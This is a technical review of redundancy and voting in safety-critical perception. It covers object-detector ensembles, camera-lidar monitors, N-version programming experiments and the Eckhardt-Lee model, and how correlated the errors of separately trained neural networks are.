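Nagao and Machida collected their images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the exact position of every object. They drove a simulated car with five forward-facing cameras through one of its towns. One camera was in the centre, and the others were 30 and 60 centimetres to each side. Each camera took 2,000 images. In one set of tests, they ran the same small detector, YOLOv8n, on the images from one to five cameras. In the other, they ran up to five different detectors on the images from the central camera.

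| Versions | Coverage | Certainty | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Two detectors | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| Three detectors | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Four detectors | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five detectors | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
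| One detector, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |

mAP is on a different scale from coverage and certainty, so an mAP below the certainty does not contradict the claimed limits. Coverage rises with every added detector, but mAP does not always rise. The second detector accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in coverage, while the fifth adds only 0.006 and lowers mAP under all three rules.

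Using the first row as the baseline makes the gains from combining detectors look larger, because YOLOv8n was not the best of the five detectors. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. Combining all five detectors gave a lower score than that under every rule, and combining four gave a higher one only with consensus. That result depends partly on Nagao and Machida's definition of consensus, which requires two votes from four detectors but three from five.

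Adding cameras raised coverage to 0.903 but lowered mAP under all three rules. Nagao and Machida judged every camera against the objects visible from the centre, and the outermost cameras alone scored 0.206 and 0.243. The cameras' different positions may partly explain these lower scores. If two parallel cameras stand 30 centimetres apart, their boxes around an object are shifted by the equivalent of 30 centimetres at the object's distance. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, that gives an IoU of (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25, even if both detectors are perfect. A car 1.8 metres wide would still reach 0.71. Unless the voter corrects for the cameras' positions, it will treat two correct views of one pedestrian as a disagreement.

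Nagao and Machida then added two more YOLO models, for a total of seven detectors, and tested all 21 pairs and all 35 triples on the central camera's images. Detectors with different architectures generally covered more of each other's errors. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, reached a coverage of 0.929, while the three pairs of YOLO models reached only 0.845 to 0.855. All three YOLO models together reached 0.869.

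However, architecture does not fully explain the differences in coverage. SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families, yet they had the lowest coverage of any pair, at 0.842. Every pair that included FCOS reached at least 0.913, so the choice of individual detectors also mattered. Training data can also make errors overlap, and comparing architectures alone cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

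Among the triples, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage, at 0.947, but scored a lower mAP together than FCOS did alone. Their mAP was 0.556 with the affirmative rule, 0.557 with consensus and 0.412 with unanimity, compared with 0.570 for FCOS. The three detectors could in principle correct many of each other's errors, but none of the rules provided a way to determine which detector was right. Only one of the 35 triples scored higher than RetinaNet alone under any rule, with an mAP of 0.593 against 0.588.

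Nagao and Machida suggest choosing the affirmative or consensus rule when coverage is high and the unanimous rule when certainty is high. Across the triples, coverage correlated with mAP under the affirmative rule (0.72), and certainty correlated more weakly with mAP under the unanimous rule (0.47). But each correlation compares different triples under the same rule, so it doesn't show which rule is best for a given triple. The affirmative rule scored higher than the unanimous rule for all 21 pairs and all 35 triples, so choosing the unanimous rule over it because certainty was high would have lowered mAP every time.

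The affirmative rule may still not be the safest for a car, because the score counts a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead the same as one far down the road and does not include the danger of braking for a litter bin. All the images also come from one simulated town, and images from the same drive resemble each other, so 2,000 of them provide less evidence than 2,000 independent images would. Nagao and Machida acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other data, other detectors or more elaborate voting rules, and plan to repeat the work on public collections of real photographs.

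### A voter in a real car

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, avoid silently deleting objects by treating a disagreement as an alarm. They fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with one detector that used camera images and another that used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their monitor compares the class, distance and box size of each object, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed set thresholds. It checks only objects within a zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Without this restriction, it would raise alarms constantly, because lidar generally reaches further and wider than a camera.

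In a car park, Aslam and colleagues placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera-based detector classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar-based one assigned no class to the few points it measured. When the box entered the zone, the monitor flagged the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop. The unanimous rule would have discarded the truck detection and let the car drive on towards a real obstacle. With only two detectors, though, the monitor could not determine which was wrong, and it would also have stopped the car for a harmless mismatch. Aslam and colleagues describe the test as qualitative and give no rate of false alarms or missed disagreements.

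If the thresholds for agreement are tight, harmless differences stop the car, and if they are loose, two detectors can disagree about a pedestrian's position without raising an alarm. Aslam and colleagues derive their thresholds from a hazard analysis, which examines what could go wrong and how serious it would be, so the acceptable difference depends on its consequences. Half a metre matters more for a pedestrian at the edge of the car's path than for a parked lorry. Gao and colleagues score recognition errors by severity and likelihood, and use the scores to weight the votes of three traffic-sign classifiers. When images were altered to fool the networks, the three-network system held up better than single networks, particularly with this weighting.

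### Timing and failure of the voter

The voter must also compare outputs from the same moment. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues argue in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (2021) that even two similar networks may not finish at the same time, so the channels need synchronising. The timing error can be large enough to prevent a match. A bicycle 1.8 metres long crossing the road at 6 metres per second moves 0.6 metres in a tenth of a second. If one channel's image is a tenth of a second older than the other's, two perfect boxes around the bicycle have an IoU of only 0.5, which is not above the threshold.

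*Redundancy in Fault Tolerant Computing*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Pisa, gives two solutions for channels that finish at different times. A common clock can synchronise the channels, or the voter can wait for all of them and identify any that fail to finish. Waiting reduces the time left for braking, so the voter needs a deadline. It also needs to distinguish an empty list of detections from a missing one, or it will treat a crashed detector as one that found a clear road.

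Finally, the voter can fail, and because all outputs pass through it, a single fault there can defeat every channel at once. *Redundancy in Fault Tolerant Computing* notes that the voter's reliability limits what redundancy can gain. If three computers each work with probability 0.99 and fail independently, at least two of them work with probability 0.9997. If the voter also works with probability 0.99, the whole system works with probability 0.9897, slightly less than one computer without a voter.

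Flad and colleagues list two remedies, voters that check themselves and redundant voters. These protect against broken hardware, but every copy of the voter would contain the same programming mistake. That risk is greater when outputs have to be compared by meaning, because a bit comparator needs only a few logic gates, whereas a voter for detections has to match classes, calculate overlaps, form groups, track time and apply several thresholds. Unlike the detectors, the voter follows written rules, so engineers can specify what it should do with any pair of boxes and test it with conventional methods.

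## Why do separately developed versions fail on the same inputs?

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before researchers studied it in neural networks. In 1975 the computer scientist Brian Randell wrote that software needs "not simple replication of programs but redundancy of design" (De Florio, 2016, *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*). Two years later Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to the others, and a voter compares the results when the programs run.

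Supporters hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on only one input in a million. Supporters also expected to save money, since each version would need less testing if the others could outvote it. By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Another two ran railway signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

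### The experiment of 1986

Engineers had assumed, without testing it, that separately developed versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It produces 241 yes-or-no results for each input, and a version failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a well-tested reference program.

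Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs, which they estimated to equal about twenty years of operation.

Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and a California version failed on all of them, although they would probably have shared no failures by chance.

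Some of the students had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

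### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than properly conducted N-version programming. They considered the testing inadequate, the rules for communication too loose and the problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own study of six versions of flight-control software, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

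In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The flight-control study had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell how often its versions failed together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their 27 programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' earlier experiments, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

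Part of the dispute was over what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system fails only if a majority of the versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority were wrong, because a system that gives no answer has not done its job either. The right definition depends on whether the system has a safe state.

Bishop (1995) objects in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the anti-missile problem may exaggerate dependence between programs. Its specification contains many OR operations, whose output is "yes" if any input is "yes". A mistake in one input therefore affects the output only when all the other inputs are "no". Suppose that happens with probability P₀, and that two programs make internal mistakes independently at rates a and b. Their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀, and they visibly fail together at the rate abP₀.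 If their visible failures were independent, that rate would be abP₀², so they fail together 1/P₀ times as often as independence would imply. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply coincident failures in the anti-missile problem by ten or even a hundred, which could account for the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found.

However, error masking cannot be the whole explanation. A later NASA experiment used 20 programs for a navigation problem with little scope for masking, and the group that ran it, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The critics' claim that a stricter process would remove most shared faults is more plausible, and some later results support it, but reducing shared faults does not by itself make failures independent.

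### Why isolation does not produce independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that versions should fail together even if the teams work in perfect isolation. Their model starts with all the programs that a team might write for a given specification, some more likely than others. The probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x is θ(x), which is high for hard inputs.

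For one particular input, two programs drawn separately are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But a system in use receives many different inputs, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes two versions fail together more often than independent ones would.

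Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability θ of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A single version fails at an average rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Two versions both fail at a rate of 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. If their failures were independent, this rate would be 0.059² = 0.0035. The true rate is about seven times as high, even though neither team influenced the other.

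When the first version fails, the chance that the input is hard rises from 10% to 85% (0.05/0.059), so the second version's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to 43%. That 43% is the error overlap α, and it happens to be close to the 0.444 that Wen and colleagues measured for traffic-sign networks. Littlewood (1996) describes the same reasoning for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. If one of two identical emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, and the other pump is more likely to fail too.

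Testing can raise the overlap. If the teams in the example removed every failure on easy inputs, each version's failure rate would drop from 0.059 to 0.050, but the joint rate would stay at 0.025 and α would rise to 0.5. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

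Eckhardt and Lee also derived the failure rate of a majority vote. With three versions, two or more fail on input x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example this averages 0.050, only slightly better than the 0.059 of one version, because a majority is wrong on hard inputs as often as a single version is. If θ on the hard inputs were 0.6 instead of 0.5, adding versions would eventually raise the failure rate. It would be 0.069 with one version, 0.065 with three, 0.068 with five and 0.071 with seven. With enough versions, the vote would be wrong on nearly every hard input.

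### When two methods find different inputs hard

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams draw from the same population of programs. A project can instead force the teams to work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Method A has its own difficulty function θ_A(x), and method B has θ_B(x). For a given input, one program from each method both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

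P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike the variance, it can also be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose each method still has its own hard 10%, with θ = 0.5, and finds the rest easy, with θ = 0.01. Each version then fails at the same rate as before, 0.059, and only the overlap between the hard sets changes:

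| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0251 |
| 50% | 0.0131 |
| 10% | 0.0035 |
| 0% | 0.0011 |

With full overlap between the two methods' hard inputs, the joint failure rate is the same as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. With no overlap, it is less than a third of what independence predicts. The rate matches independence at 10% overlap, which is the overlap expected if B's hard inputs were a random tenth of all inputs. Two methods therefore beat independence only if their hard inputs overlap less than expected by chance, but reducing the overlap can make joint failures much rarer even if it stays well above 10%.

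Bishop describes negatively correlated failures in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and another could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they could never both cause a failure on the same input. Two pedestrian alarms would have the same property if one's only errors were false alarms and the other's only errors were missed pedestrians.

Negative correlation is hard to arrange on purpose. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the correlation was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately inserted faults, which they call contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method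 A, a pair with one program from each can fail together more often than two programs from A. With majority voting among three versions, mixing methods can make the result worse even when all the methods are equally reliable.

### Dependent versions can still be worth having

A second version can still help when failures are not independent. In the first example, two versions fail together less than half as often as one fails alone. The gains measured for ordinary software are often larger. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs into groups of three, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, about 17 times lower. Bishop reports an average 13-fold improvement in a later flight-control experiment with a stricter development process, or 58-fold if the voter could also correct a faulty version. For the NASA programs, Bishop gives only a 4-fold improvement, while the rates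 that Knight and Leveson quote imply about 30-fold. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found both effects again in programs written by AI agents. The programs failed together more often than independence would predict, but voting still reduced failures.

A majority vote among all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs would have made no mistakes in a million tests, because at most eight of them failed on any one input. The programs' failures were far from independent, but θ apparently stayed well below one half.

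Individual systems differ widely from these averages. Some groups of three in the Knight–Leveson data were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In the NASA experiment, most groups masked every failure, but about a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20% or less. A manufacturer builds only one group and has to show that it is safe. Littlewood and colleagues write that nobody can claim, without measuring the pair, that two versions with a failure rate of one in a thousand make a system with a rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low.

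The money for a second version might do more good elsewhere. One version with twice the testing might be as reliable as two ordinary versions, and the experiments leave this largely unresolved. Airbus and Boeing both used diverse processors, in the A320 family and the 777 respectively, but only the Airbus aircraft also used diverse software. Boeing decided against it because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

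### What carries over to trained networks

The same algebra applies to networks if θ(x) is the chance that a newly trained network gets input x wrong. One training procedure can produce many different networks because training has random elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks from separate runs of the same procedure correspond to Eckhardt and Lee's two isolated teams. Changing the random seed produces a different network but does not change which inputs are hard for networks trained by that procedure. A different architecture, training set or sensor may change which inputs are hard, as a different method does in the Littlewood–Miller model.

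Networks trained on the same data can also share its gaps, because the data serves as their common specification. Engineers testing the self-driving golf cart described in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* placed a panel with a picture of a car in front of it. The detector often labelled the panel a bed, probably because the white space around the car was unlike its training images. A second detector trained on the same images could easily make a similar mistake. Testing may not reveal such gaps if the test images come from the same collection. Bishop describes a parallel in reactor software, where the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found in total but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

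Consistently wrong labels can cause every network trained on them to make the same mistake, which is scored as correct if the test set has the same wrong labels. If only the test label is wrong, all the networks that classify the input correctly appear to fail together. Some inputs are also ambiguous. If snow covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, θ is high for any network that uses a camera, however its developers train it.

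The analogy is imperfect in several ways, one of which is that θ(x) is often easier to estimate for networks. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers can rarely estimate it for software, because they would need many independently written programs. Training 50 small networks is often practical, and the fraction that misread a test image is an estimate of θ for that image. Averaging the squares of these estimates over all the test images roughly predicts how often a new pair of networks will fail together.

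Networks can be less independent than isolated programmers, however, because developers often start from the same pretrained network and adapt it to their own task. Two such networks share whatever the original failed to learn, so the probability that both fail on a given image x may exceed θ(x)². If θ describes networks built from many different starting points, the Eckhardt–Lee formula would then underestimate their joint failure rate.

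Networks also fail far more often than the programs of 1986. On some images θ may exceed one half, and majority voting does not help on those images. The joint failure rate also depends on how common hard images are. If fog raised the share of hard inputs in the first example from 10% to 20%, the joint failure rate would double from 0.025 to 0.050 without any change in either network.

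## Does training networks differently make their errors independent?

Developers who want two networks to fail on different inputs can change several things, each of which could remove a different shared problem:

| What differs | Shared problem it could remove | Example of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training that happens to stop at a poor network | Everything below |
| Architecture | A type of network that cannot represent some distinction | Gaps in the training images |
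| Training images | Situations missing from one collection | Situations missing from both |
| Labels | A mistake that one annotation team makes repeatedly | Images that mislead any annotator |
| Training objective | Reliance on a pattern that one objective happens to reward | Patterns that both objectives reward |
| Pretrained starting network | Blind spots inherited from it | Gaps in the images used to adapt it |
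| Sensor | Glare, darkness or dirt that affects one kind of sensor | An object hidden from both |

The first three rows correspond to the three causes of model insufficiency that Delseny and colleagues describe. The table lists only the possible effects of each choice.

Researchers usually measure shared errors with the error correlation, ρ. They score each network on every test input, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. The result is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks are wrong on exactly the same inputs. For two networks with the same error rate p:

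P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks each have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, their error overlap is α = p + ρ(1 − p). The overlap nearly equals the correlation when errors are rare, but it can be large even at low correlation when errors are common, because two poor networks often fail together by chance. Wen and colleagues' traffic-sign networks had p = 0.0629 and α = 0.444, which gives a correlation of about 0.41.

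### What separate training images changed

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, ran early experiments on this question. Their networks were tiny by current standards, with two convolutional layers and one output layer. The experiments used two datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes).

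They trained pairs of networks with the same or different training images, architectures and methods of drawing the initial weights. They trained each of the eight combinations ten times. To vary the images, they split one collection into two parts with no images in common. To vary the architecture, they added a third convolutional layer to one network.

Only changing the training images noticeably affected the correlation between errors. Changing the architecture or the initial weights altered it by at most 0.01. Pairs with the same training images, architecture and initial weights had a correlation of 0.71 on letters rather than 1, so the random elements of training already make some errors differ. Statistical tests rejected independence for all eight combinations of these choices.

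The table averages the results over architectures and initial weights. The formula above gives the share of images on which both networks were wrong.

| | Same training images | Separate training images |
|---|---|---|
| Letters: error correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Letters: one network wrong | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Letters: both wrong | about 6.5% | about 6.4% |
| Photographs: error correlation | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |
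| Photographs: one network wrong | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| Photographs: both wrong | about 23% | about 26% |

The lower correlation brought almost no safety benefit. On letters, the networks were wrong together about as often as before. On photographs, they were wrong together more often because each network had become less accurate. This loss of accuracy is puzzling, since Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on half of the images to make the comparison fair.

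A developer with enough images for two full collections might avoid this loss. If the letter networks had kept their 8.9% error rate while the correlation fell to 0.58, both would have been wrong on about 5.5% of letters instead of 6.5%. Two halves of one collection also come from the same source, so they probably have much the same gaps. Images from other cities and cameras might lower the correlation further.

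Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether difficulty explains the correlation, as the Eckhardt–Lee model suggests. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If uncertainty measured difficulty perfectly, errors within a group would be independent. In the most uncertain group of letters, the correlation fell to about 0.45 with shared training images and about 0.25 with separate ones, still too high for independence.

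For the half of the letters on which the networks were most certain, the correlation was at least 0.96. When one network was confidently wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. The sorting partly explains this, since an image counts as certain only if both networks are confident, and two confident networks will usually choose the same label. Some of the apparent errors may also come from wrong labels in the test set. Even so, the result suggests that a second network will catch few of the errors that a confidence threshold misses.

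### Penalising shared errors

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained two networks together and penalised them for making the same mistake. Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The penalty adds a second term to that loss:

1. Find the training images that the first network currently gets wrong.
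2. For each of them, take the probability q that the second network gives to the first network's wrong label.
3. Add −log(1 − q) to the penalty.
4. Repeat with the networks' roles swapped, average over the images, and multiply the result by a weight, λ.

Suppose the first network reads a handwritten "l" as an "i". If the second network gives "i" a probability of 0.9, the penalty for this image is 2.3 before weighting. If it gives "i" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1. Training therefore pushes the second network to give "i" a lower probability.

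When the first network is wrong, the second can also reduce the penalty by outputting a different wrong letter. This would help a voter that compares labels, but it would not lower the error correlation, which counts any image that both networks get wrong.

Without the penalty, the two networks had an average accuracy of just over 91% on letters and a joint accuracy of about 93.5%. With λ = 7.5, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point, while average accuracy fell slightly. With λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped to about 72%.

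Gottschalk and colleagues define joint accuracy both as the share of images on which at least one network is right and as the accuracy after adding the two networks' probabilities. The 93.5% figure fits the first definition, because both networks would then be wrong on 6.5% of letters, matching the table above. If they used that definition, the mild penalty removed about one in seven of the errors that comparing the networks' outputs could miss.

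The strong penalty was counterproductive. Two networks that are each wrong on 28% of letters would both be wrong on 7.8% of letters even if their errors were independent. That is more than the 6.5% for the ordinary pair, whose errors were highly correlated.

With five networks, the penalty harmed majority voting sooner than it harmed coverage:

| | Trained separately | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
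| Mean error correlation | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| At least one network right | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| At least three right | 92% | 90% | 64% |
| All five right | 85% | 76% | 30% |

The main effect of training with λ = 100 was to lower the accuracy of four networks to between 39% and 73%, while the fifth kept an accuracy of 91%. For comparison, if five networks, each 92% accurate, failed independently, at least three of them would be right on more than 99% of letters.

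Gottschalk and colleagues also penalised the correlation itself. This made the correlation negative but improved the networks' combined results even less than the first penalty did. A low correlation is useful only if the networks remain accurate.

Another reason to doubt that this penalty would work on modern networks is that it acts only on training images that a network gets wrong. Large networks often learn to classify nearly all of their training images correctly, which leaves the penalty little to act on. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Abe and colleagues in which other ways of encouraging diversity reduced the benefit of combining deep networks for classification.

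### Giving networks different inputs

Giving the networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation much more. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional handwritten digits to five fixed angles and projected them onto flat images. Each of five networks received its own angle. The mean correlation was about 0.25 without the penalty, and adding the penalty brought no further benefit.

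Individually, the five networks were weak, with accuracies between 70% and 82%, but when Gottschalk and colleagues added up the networks' probabilities, accuracy reached 89%. Doing the same with five networks that all received the same images of letters raised accuracy by only about one point.

The low correlation makes these networks look safer as a pair than they were. With an average error rate of about 25%, a correlation of 0.24 gives an overlap of 0.43, so a second network would miss about 43% of the first one's errors. The traffic-sign networks had about the same overlap, despite a much higher correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their rotated digits are only a simplified stand-in for different sensors, and that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

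An older study did use different physical measurements, although they came from a simulator. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, describe networks that diagnosed a ship's diesel engine. Each network decided whether fuel injection was early, late or normal, using the pressure in the cylinder, the temperature, or both. The error correlations depended strongly on what differed:

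| What differed between the networks | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Training sets, with no examples in common | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Measurements | Three quarters within 0.05 of zero |

Among the exceptions in the last row, some pressure and temperature networks had a correlation of up to 0.40, and a network using temperature alone and one using both measurements had a correlation of up to 0.77. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) offers an explanation, finding that models with partly overlapping inputs make similar errors when the inputs they share are the most informative ones. Two channels that each combine camera and lidar data may therefore be less diverse than a camera channel and a lidar channel.

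Sharkey and Sharkey selected three networks, trained on different measurements, that shared no errors on 314 test examples. A majority vote among them was also right on all 100 examples in a second test set. But the first test set was too small to show whether the networks' errors were independent. Each network was about 98% accurate, so it made only five or six errors on that set. Two such networks would share about 0.1 errors on average if they failed independently, and about 0.5 if the second repeated a tenth of the first one's errors.

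Sharkey and Sharkey got the same result without using different sensors. They assembled another group of three networks that used only pressure data, which for two of the networks was first distorted by passing it through other networks. This group also made no shared errors on either test set. But they had tried several distortions and kept two that produced no shared errors on the first set, so only the 100 examples in the second set provide an independent check.

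### When a different architecture helps

Gottschalk and colleagues found that architecture barely mattered, whereas Nagao and Machida found that object detectors from different families generally covered more of each other's errors. The most obvious explanation is that Gottschalk and colleagues only added one layer to a small network, while Nagao and Machida's detectors differed in most of their design.

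Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers with a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. This share was lowest when only the initial weights differed. It was higher with different training settings, and rose further with different architectures, then different training objectives, then different training datasets.

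Most of these comparisons used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy cannot explain much of the pattern. The most different model in that range, a version of ALIGN, was trained on a separate, very large dataset with a different objective. Its accuracy was 75.5% and ResNet-50's was 76.5%, but combining the two raised accuracy to 83.4%. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore have quite different weaknesses. CLIP, another model trained on separate data, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature.

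The order of these effects is clearer than their causes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had only two models in the different-objectives category, and the models trained on other data often differed in objective and architecture too. The result supports changing several things at once, but it does not show how much each change contributes.

Even a very different type of model may catch few additional errors if it learns from the same images. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained several models on the same Belgian traffic signs. A small convolutional network was wrong on 130 of 2,520 test images. His coverage figures show how many of those 130 errors each of the other models shared, and the correlations follow from the counts:

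| Second model | Its own errors | Errors shared with the first network | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with an additional layer | 157 | 96 | 0.65 |
| Network without convolutional layers | 247 | 106 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 373 | 114 | 0.48 |
| Support vector machine | 294 | 93 | 0.43 |

The last two models are not neural networks. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine separates classes with boundaries that lie as far as possible from the training examples. The support vector machine caught 37 of the first network's errors, only three more than the convolutional network with an additional layer, and the random forest caught 16. Both models look much more diverse than the network with the additional layer when judged by correlation, but mainly because they made many errors of their own, which would cause a comparing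 voter to withhold more correct labels.

The same problem affects comparisons between object detectors, because coverage can rise just because a detector is more accurate. But accuracy does not explain all the differences Nagao and Machida found. Their best pair combined FCOS with SSD, the least accurate of the five detectors they scored individually. Pairing FCOS with RetinaNet, the most accurate, gave the lowest coverage of any pair that included FCOS. FCOS and RetinaNet both use a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, whereas SSD uses a different one. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that detectors with different names can still share the component that matters most.

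Architecture can also matter when the training data stay the same. Choi and colleagues trained networks with two modern architectures from scratch to outline structures in medical images, and measured how closely the quality of different networks' outlines correlated across images. On heart scans, the correlation was 0.13 higher between networks with the same architecture than between networks with different ones. For the optic cup, a structure in the eye, it was 0.32 higher. Substantial changes in architecture can therefore reduce shared failures, but the benefit varies with the task.

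### Networks that start from the same pretrained model

When developers fine-tune several networks from the same pretrained backbone (train it further on their own images), the networks inherit its weaknesses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes this with the same algebra as the Eckhardt–Lee model. Let q be the probability that a fine-tuned network gets a particular image wrong, given its backbone, and let E denote the average over backbones. Two networks with independently chosen backbones both get the image wrong with probability E[q]². If they share a backbone, the probability is E[q²], which is at least as high.

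Suppose half of the available backbones are poor at recognising signs in fog, so that a network fine-tuned from one of them fails on a foggy image with probability q = 0.6, while for the other half q = 0.1. The average failure probability is then 0.35. Two networks with separately chosen backbones both fail with probability 0.35² ≈ 0.12. If they share a backbone, the probability is (0.6² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.185, about 50% higher. If the team has chosen a poor backbone, fine-tuning again generally does not fix the problem.

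Choi and colleagues measured the effect with 11 public pretrained image models. They kept each model fixed, trained small output layers on top of it, and tested the resulting networks on five tasks, including outlining polyps, brain tumours and a chamber of the heart. When two networks used the same pretrained model, or two closely related ones, their quality scores had a mean correlation of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. For other pairs, the mean correlation was 0.23 to 0.68.

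Sharing pretrained weights mattered more than sharing an architecture. Choi and colleagues compared five models with broadly the same architecture but different pretraining. When outlining the optic disc in the eye, networks built on different models had a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.97 for networks built on the same model.

To show what this means for redundancy, Choi and colleagues convert the correlation between failures into an effective number of models:

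effective number = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

Here M is the number of models, and ρ is the mean correlation between their failures. Four models count as four if their failures are independent and as one if they always fail together. Choi and colleagues treated roughly the worst third of all outlines as failures. By this measure, groups of four different pretrained models counted as between 1.6 and 2.9 models on average. These figures describe how much the failures vary together, not how many independent channels a system contains.

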